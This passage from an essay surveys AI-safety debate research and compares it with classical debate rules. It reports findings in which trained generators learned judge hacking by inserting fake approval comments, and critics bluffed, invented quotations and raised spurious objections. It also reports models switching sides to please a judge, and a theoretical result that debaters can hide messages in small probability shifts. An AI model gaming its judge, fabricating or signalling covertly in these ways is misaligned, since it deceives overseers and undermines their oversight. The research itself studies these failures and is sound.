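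*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing the opponent's job. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover then chooses one where it thinks the estimator is wrong and says whether the probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. This puts the burden of proof on the prover, as the Islamic rules put it on whoever made the claim.

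In an argument with one false step in a hundred, an estimator that doesn't know which step is false can give each one a probability of 99 per cent. These estimates are right on average, so the prover can't reliably name a step where the estimator is wrong in a particular direction. But if the claim needs all hundred steps, and we treat them as independent, the probability that they are all true is only about 37 per cent, so the prover loses.

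An honest prover whose hundred steps are all true faces the same difficulty, because raising the probability of one step from 99 to 100 per cent hardly changes the total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee victory to an honest prover only if it can find a stable argument, one that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn. Several independent lines of support would help. A true claim supported only by delicate arguments loses, which they regard as erring on the side of safety. Many long philosophical arguments would probably lose in this way. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the original definition of stability, which had led to an error in the main theorem.

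The first attempt to train language models on this game failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small models and questions about long passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover often broke a claim into parts that had little to do with it. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and they say their result doesn't refute the theory. Their measurements suggest a simpler explanation. The prover hardly changed during training, so these models didn't learn the game, and the experiment doesn't show how a model that had learnt it would behave. The debates were also too shallow to test obfuscation.

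### Which classical rules have researchers tried?

Some features of AI debate have close classical counterparts. In this table, "tested" means researchers compared debates with and without the feature. "Partly tested" means they tried something similar, or their comparison left an important question open. "Untested" means none of the experiments described below included such a comparison.

| Classical rule or practice | Counterpart in AI debate | Evidence |
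|---|---|---|
| An opponent who looks for faults | A critic that trains against the system giving answers | Tested |
| Short speeches | A word limit for the critic | Tested |
| A chance to answer the opponent | A rebuttal round | Tested, with mixed results |
| Arguing a side one doesn't believe | Assigning sides to debaters | Partly tested |
| Not playing to the powerful | Hiding the judge's opinions from the debaters | Partly tested |
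| A master who answers the arguments | A judge that checks the critic's claims | Partly tested |
| Judges who speak before their seniors can influence them | Panels whose members vote separately | Partly tested |
| Dharmakīrti's draws | Verdicts in which nobody wins | Partly tested |
| Points of defeat | Automatic defeat for a debater caught lying | Untested |
| Penalties for an arbiter who judges wrongly | Training the judge along with the debaters | Untested |
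| Recording the losing view | Keeping minority verdicts for later review | Untested |

### A generator against a critic

Kenton and colleagues gave their debaters unequal roles, as Aristotle and the Tibetan monasteries did. A generator solved a mathematics problem, and a critic argued that the solution was wrong. One model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash learned both roles. The judge was a smaller model that did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution, and each debater's score was its share of the votes. If six votes favoured the generator, it scored 0.75 and the critic scored 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

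They also trained a generator without a critic. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the judge kept raising its marks. The generator had learnt judge hacking, or winning through a judge's systematic errors. It inserted comments written as if the judge or the critic had already approved the solution. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this about 90 per cent of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

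With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent. The peak was 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained directly on the right answers. The steady accuracy matters more than the small gain of two points, because people who train a system on questions they can't answer have no way to tell when its accuracy starts to fall.

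In early runs without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour length. Aristotle listed speaking at excessive length among the fouls of debate. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped the critic from dominating, but they leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think designers still need a restriction that avoids this problem.

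Asking the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. The researchers usually told it that its first duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told simply to attack. This result is discouraging for virtue theories of argument, though an instruction is a crude substitute for character. Rewards also overrode bad instructions. A generator told to give wrong answers soon ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

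The exception was a critic told to mislead, arguing before a weakened judge that couldn't reason before it answered. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them, although the generator's accuracy still improved. Telling a system to mislead is also a mild test, since a system that has learnt to mislead may be harder to correct. Kenton and colleagues leave that case for later work.

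Adding a rebuttal round showed no benefit with the normal judge. With the weakened judge, it raised the generator's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The critic bluffed and made up quotations, and the generator answered in capital letters and accused the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested untrained debaters on programming problems and logic puzzles and found that rebuttals made no measurable difference. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other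 two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis, since five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Medieval masters had to answer the arguments they rejected, and a similar duty might keep an AI judge from taking the critic's word, though a judge can also write a long reply that only repeats what it has heard.

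Training against a critic doesn't always protect the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment with a similar design where the generator's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and judge hacking got worse. They point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems, and they think this led the researchers to restrict its reasoning artificially. That may explain the different results, but the two experiments also used different models and training methods, so nobody can yet say which difference mattered.

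### Choosing a side

The systems in the 2018 proposal choose their own answers, but many later experiments assign them sides, as student tournaments do. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters with assigned sides helped judges answer questions about a text more accurately. This was an early success, as previous attempts to train debaters had not clearly helped judges.

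A system assigned to defend a false answer isn't lying if it believes that answer, and it may argue as well as its opponent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore measured four language models' beliefs before having them debate. They asked the models about moral dilemmas and disputed questions, such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity, and kept the 145 cases on which every model gave the same answer after rewording. Each model then argued both for and against its own view.

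All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. The judge, a weaker language model, chose the same side of a given question about 85 per cent of the time, whoever was debating. If it shared most of the debaters' opinions, they would win more often with their own views even if they argued both sides equally well. When a different model compared single arguments without knowing which were sincere, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. People who argue an assigned side tend to come to believe it, but the experiment didn't measure whether the models did.

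The researchers also let the models choose a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them. The models often switched to the judge's side, but did so much less when they had no description. Xunzi told debaters not to court the powerful. A designer can make it harder for AI debaters to court the judge by not telling them what the judge thinks, though they may still guess.

Speaking second was an advantage in all but one of the match-ups where debaters took turns. Kovařík and Carey had found the same advantage in their model, where whoever speaks last can choose a fact after seeing everything the other side has revealed. The remedy is to have both sides submit each statement at the same time and show the judge the statements in both orders.

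### Who should judge?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses an earlier suggestion that debate helps only judges who have a minimum level of ability. It reports mostly negative findings from an experiment in which people with no programming experience judged debates about code.

People did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before a debate to 57.6 per cent after it, only a little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In another group, each person questioned a single AI adviser that was arguing for one answer, and accuracy didn't improve. Across the debate and group discussion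 experiments, people were right 75 per cent of the time when they said they were at least 85 per cent confident, but they were that confident in only about a quarter of their answers.

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that change could be due to chance, and a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The stronger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their answers than people's, but this doesn't explain why debate made other models worse.

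Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining several judges. Separate voting worked best among people. Like the rabbis' speaking order, it keeps judges from copying one another. After the debates, majority votes were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3 per cent of the time. Discussion after the debate did not help. The researchers calculated the voting figures by grouping answers people had already given, rather than by observing real panels.

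Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference. Forcing three copies of one model to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. In panels of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. But discussion among seven judges from a mixture of models raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. A designer would therefore do better to look for judges that make different mistakes than to add more copies of the same model.

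Debaters can change people's verdicts by exploiting errors of judgment as well as by arguing well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories in which the culprit was known. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's case to exploit common errors of judgment, without letting it invent evidence. Verdicts shifted towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

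Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a manipulation chosen at random would probably have less effect. A system that trained for thousands of rounds against human judges might find more effective ones. In the study, only one side at a time used manipulation. If both sides did, the effects might cancel out, but the judge would then be choosing between two manipulative cases.

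A large panel does not protect against a manipulation that works on most people. Suppose a false case has a 45 per cent chance of persuading each of twenty-three independent judges. The majority will be wrong less than a third of the time. If a trick raises that chance to 53.6 per cent, the majority will be wrong nearly two thirds of the time.

### Must somebody win?

In a zero-sum debate, a critic gains nothing by agreeing with a correct answer. Under Kenton and colleagues' scoring, a critic earns 0 if it concedes and all eight votes go to its opponent, but 0.125 if it raises a petty objection and wins one vote. Their critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems, which occasionally earned it part of the reward. Dharmakīrti's rules gave opponents a similar incentive to allege false faults.

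Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the answer, and both sides could win or both could lose. This removes the penalty for an honest concession. But they didn't train their debaters, so they couldn't see what systems would learn from such a rule. If both sides win whenever the judge accepts an answer, the critic can win by approving a wrong answer that looks right. Zero-sum scoring prevents this collusion, which is a good reason to keep it unless somebody can check some of the answers independently.

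Kenton and colleagues tried a few debates that permitted draws, the closest test so far of Dharmakīrti's proposal. These preliminary runs did no better than training without a critic, and they don't report what counted as a draw. Under Dharmakīrti's rule, a debater with a faulty proof didn't win even if the opponent missed the fault, so using the rule in training would require a judge that finds faults the critic has missed. Weak judges often can't do that, so his full scheme seems least practical when the judge is weak, which is when AI debate is most needed.

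*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) considers a milder version, in which judges decide only when one side has positively proved its case. This could protect them from obfuscated arguments, but many debates would end without a verdict. The paper also drops the 2018 proposal's rule that a debater caught in a lie automatically loses. Like the Indian points of defeat, that rule would deter lying if judges recognised lies reliably. The weakened judge in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues believed the critic's invented errors, so the rule could have made an honest generator lose.

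### True statements with a hidden aim

All these rules are meant to produce a correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that a debater can help the judge reach one and still use the debate to influence what the judge thinks about another matter. Several sets of true statements may support the same verdict, and the debater can choose the set that also has this influence. For instance, Ana could win a fair argument about the rotten trunk with examples that also make the manager distrust Ben's gardener.

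Holland and colleagues show this mathematically for a debate where one side reports probabilities over many rounds. Because the rules have to tolerate small errors, a debater can report slightly high to convey one message and slightly low to convey another. These small shifts add up over many rounds, much as repeated tosses reveal whether a coin lands heads 51 or 49 per cent of the time. Somebody who sees one toss can do barely better than guessing, but somebody who sees ten thousand can identify the coin correctly about 98 per cent of the time.

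The paper proposes a partial remedy in which the opponent also looks for small errors that keep going in the same direction. This gives the judge more work and limits only the kind of message the paper studies. Because the paper is theoretical, it doesn't show that AI systems send such messages or that people would be influenced by them. It does show that a high rate of correct verdicts doesn't establish that a debate is harmless. The medieval and Islamic rule of keeping to one question at a time wouldn't help here, because every statement can be relevant to the question.

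### Questions without an answer key

Apart from the 2025 study of moral and disputed questions, these experiments used questions with known answers: mathematics, code, logic puzzles, facts about science and detective stories. Researchers need such answers to tell whether debate improved a verdict. The improvements have not been shown to carry over to philosophy. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to distinguish persuasive arguments from sound ones.

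The 2025 study comes closest to a test on open questions, but it could measure only which side won. The results don't show whether the judge chose the same side so often because that side had the better case or because the judge already favoured it, and the Confucian and the Mohist in Zhuangzi's argument would disagree about that as well.

Researchers could still test parts of a philosophical debate. Without knowing whether people have free will, they could take a careful argument about it, insert a known fallacy, and see whether a debate helps the judge find it. They could then repeat the test with the original argument to see how often the critic persuades the judge that a sound step is fallacious. A debate rule that passed both tests would help judges find the kinds of faults researchers know how to insert, but these might not include the ones that matter most in philosophy.
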